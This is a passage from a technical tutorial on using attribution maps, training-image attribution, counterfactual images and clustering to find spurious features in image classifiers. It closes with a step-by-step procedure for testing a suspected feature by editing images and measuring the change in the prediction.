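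This is good evidence that maps of ordinary images can contain traces of an unknown spurious feature. But the detector may have responded to something other than reliance on that feature, because the faulty and normal networks were trained on different data, which may have left other traces in the maps.

The result is also of little direct use to the engineer. To train the detector, she would need dozens of networks known to be faulty and dozens known to be sound, all for the same task. She could make the faulty ones by planting a spurious feature, but she would have to choose which feature to plant. Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate detector for each feature, and did not show that one trained on stripes would recognise a network that relied on a hospital tag.

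Rare faults add to the difficulty. Suppose that one network in twenty is faulty and that a detector is right 80% of the time about both kinds. If it flags a network on the basis of one map, the probability that the network is really faulty is

$$\frac{0.8\times0.05}{0.8\times0.05+0.2\times0.95} \approx 17\%$$

Combining explanation maps from many images could raise a detector's accuracy, unless the detector makes the same mistake on every map from a given network. A company that repeatedly trains similar classifiers could plausibly build a detector using a wide range of planted spurious features. It would then have to test the detector on kinds of features left out of the detector's training, because those stand in for unknown spurious features.

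### Tracing a prediction to part of a training image

The tag may be missing from the X-ray on the engineer's screen, but if the network learned to rely on it, it must have been in the training images. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, therefore make maps of training images. Their method starts from one test prediction:

1. Calculate how the loss on the test image would change with each of the network's weights. This gives a long list of numbers, $g_{\text{test}}$.
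2. Do the same for each training image to get $g_i$.
3. Rank the training images by the cosine similarity of $g_i$ and $g_{\text{test}}$. If it is positive, a small training step on image $i$ would also reduce the loss on the test image. If it is negative, the step would increase it.
4. For the training images with the most influence, calculate how the similarity would change with each pixel:

$$\text{map}_i = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\cos(g_i,\,g_{\text{test}})$$

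They illustrate the aim with a linear model in which the exact answer is known. The correct rule is $y=x_1+x_2$, but $x_2$ is zero in every training example except one, $(0,c)$. Training includes a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights. For the test input $(0,t)$, the trained model predicts

$$\frac{t\,c^2}{c^2+\lambda}$$

With $c=2$, $\lambda=1$ and $t=3$, this is 2.4. All of it comes from the second feature of that one training example, since no other example contains information about $x_2$. An attribution map of the test input would show that $x_2$ matters, but not where the model learned to use it.

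In their main demonstration, Bacha and George put a red square in the bottom right corner of training photographs of sheep and left the photographs of cows unchanged. The network learned to use the square and often misclassified sheep without it as cows. Grad-CAM's map for one of these mistakes mostly highlighted the sheep, which did not reveal the cause. But the most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and their maps highlighted the square. Someone who had not suspected the square could have discovered it this way.

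Bacha and George say that Grad-CAM could not have revealed the square because the test image didn't contain one. That is almost right, but a faithful map might highlight the empty corner if the network relied on the square's absence. Even then, few people would guess from a highlighted patch of grass that something was missing.

They also tested the maps of training images numerically on CIFAR-10. They kept only the highest-ranked pixels of a training image, replaced the rest with the average colour, took one training step on this altered image, and measured the change in the loss on the test image. Keeping the top 20% of pixels lowered the loss by 0.08 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.08. At 70%, the advantage over random pixels was no longer clear. Scattered random pixels are an easy baseline to beat because they destroy every shape in the picture. An edge filter would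 have been a harder baseline because it keeps the outlines.

In another experiment, they trained networks to recognise dogs, ships and cars, and put a coloured patch on between 0% and 100% of the training dogs. They then added the patch to test photographs of ships. When more of the training dogs had the patch, the networks mistook more of these ships for dogs, and a larger share of the strongest attribution in harmful training images fell on the patch. One would hope to see this rise in attribution, but part of it could occur simply because more of the harmful images would have a patch to highlight. The test ships also contained the patch, so the evidence for how well the method works when the feature is absent comes from the sheep example, not this experiment.

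The method requires the training data, which a hospital that buys a classifier often won't have. It also has the weaknesses of gradient maps. If the spurious feature were a blurred background, a map of a training image could highlight the background, but the engineer would still have to work out that the classifier was relying on the blur.

### Changing the picture until the prediction changes

A counterfactual image is an altered version of an image that gets a different prediction. It can show a property such as blur directly, because the viewer compares two pictures instead of looking at a map. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, generate such images with an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder turns an image into a shorter list of numbers $z$ and a decoder $D$ turns the list back into an image.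 They move $z$ in the direction that lowers the score of a classifier $f$:

$$z_\lambda = z - \lambda\,\frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z}$$

The method increases $\lambda$ in steps until the score has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise again. The decoder then generates the new image. Without the decoder, the same procedure could produce a change too faint to see, but the decoder tends to generate realistic images.

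To avoid having to inspect thousands of pictures, Cohen and colleagues run other classifiers on each original and its counterfactual. For a second classifier $f_1$, they calculate

$$\text{relative change} = \frac{\text{change in } f_1}{\text{change in } f}$$

If the score for "pointy nose" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and the score for "arched eyebrows" falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the relative change is 0.5. A value near 0 means that the features altered for one classifier hardly affect the other.

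They applied this to existing classifiers of celebrity photographs. "Male" and "big nose" often occurred together in both the labels and the predictions, but the relative change was low, so the classifiers apparently didn't use one as a sign of the other. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" were only weakly related in the labels, yet the relative change was high. A search for correlations in the training data would have flagged the first pair and missed the second.

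To check the method, they built a faulty smile classifier by adding 0.3 times the score for arched eyebrows to the score for smiling. In their example image, the relative change for arched eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97, and the eyebrows in the counterfactual visibly changed. This was an easy test, because they detected the fault with the same eyebrow classifier they had used to create it.

A high relative change also doesn't show which classifier relies on the wrong feature. The pointy-nose classifier may use eyebrows, or the eyebrow classifier may use noses. The face classifiers differed only in their last layer, so they all used the same internal features. This makes it more likely that a change made for one would affect another.

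Counterfactuals can in principle reveal a feature that is missing from the original image. If a network calls a sheep a cow because the photograph has no red square in the corner, altering the photograph to lower the "cow" score might add one. But the decoder has to be able to draw the square. A decoder trained on ordinary photographs of sheep may never have seen one, and would probably change the animal instead. The engineer would see a plausible picture and could easily conclude that the network was looking at the animal.

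### A patch that the maps exposed

Attribution maps can reveal a spurious feature under some conditions. In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) trained a small network on photographs of cats and dogs in which the cats usually had a red patch and the dogs a blue one. The network correctly classified 96.5% of test images with the same pattern but only 54% when they randomised the patch colours, so it had learned almost nothing about the animals.

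Kroeger and Bindschaedler examined the classifier with several gradient-based methods, including Integrated Gradients. On images with red or blue patches, the maps placed almost all the attribution inside the patch, so an engineer with no suspicions would probably have noticed the classifier's reliance on it. On images with green or cyan patches, the attribution was scattered. A green patch has edges as sharp as a red one's, so visual prominence alone can't explain the maps, although the paper shows only a few examples.

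The feature was easy to find in this case because the patch was small, brightly coloured and present in the images they examined, and the network used almost nothing else. The source tag in the horse photographs was similar in most of these respects. The hospital tag in Adebayo and colleagues' study was also visible, but their normal networks' maps highlighted it too, so an engineer would have learned little from seeing it on a map.

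Kroeger and Bindschaedler's own method examines groups of images instead of maps of single images. It divides the network's internal states into clusters at several layers and groups the images that pass through the same sequence of clusters. One group contained 4,578 images, nearly all of dogs but including 52 of cats. All but two of the images had a blue patch, so at least 50 of the cat images did. Someone looking through the group could have discovered the patch without already knowing about it, because the misplaced cats show which images the network represents similarly. A group of images with blurred backgrounds might be just as recognisable, though the experiment did not test this.

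### From a suspicion to a measurement

The engineer can use any of these methods to get ideas, as long as she doesn't treat a highlighted feature as a finding. For the knee classifier, she could work in this order:

1. **Inspect.** Look at maps for every class and for both right and wrong predictions. If the training data is available, look at the most influential training images as well. Grouping similar maps or images makes rare patterns easier to spot.
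2. **Form a hypothesis.** Turn anything suspicious into a prediction that could fail, such as "adding the hospital tag raises the probability of grade 2 arthritis". If a map highlights the background, write down several possibilities, including its brightness, its sharpness and any objects in it.
3. **Change the feature.** Add the tag to images that lack it and remove it from images that have it. Make a control edit of the same size each time, as DeGrave and colleagues did with random patches. For sharpness, blur the background of some images and leave the knee alone.
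4. **Measure the change in the prediction.** Compare the effect of the tag with the effect of the control edit on the same images.

If $p$ is the network's probability for grade 2, the quantity to estimate in the last step is

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[p(x_i\text{ with the tag}) - p(x_i\text{ with the control edit})\big]$$

Suppose the average difference over 400 images is 0.22, with a standard deviation of 0.30. The standard error is $0.30/\sqrt{400}=0.015$, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.25. The tag clearly affects the network, regardless of what the maps showed. This measurement is necessary even if a map strongly highlights the tag, because the impossibility theorems rule out a general guarantee that SHAP or Integrated Gradients scores predict the effect of such a change.

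An engineer who tests many features should retest any feature that shows an effect on images she did not use in the search, just as a classifier chosen as the best of several needs a new test. If the effect is close to zero, she can drop that feature and go back to the images for another idea.
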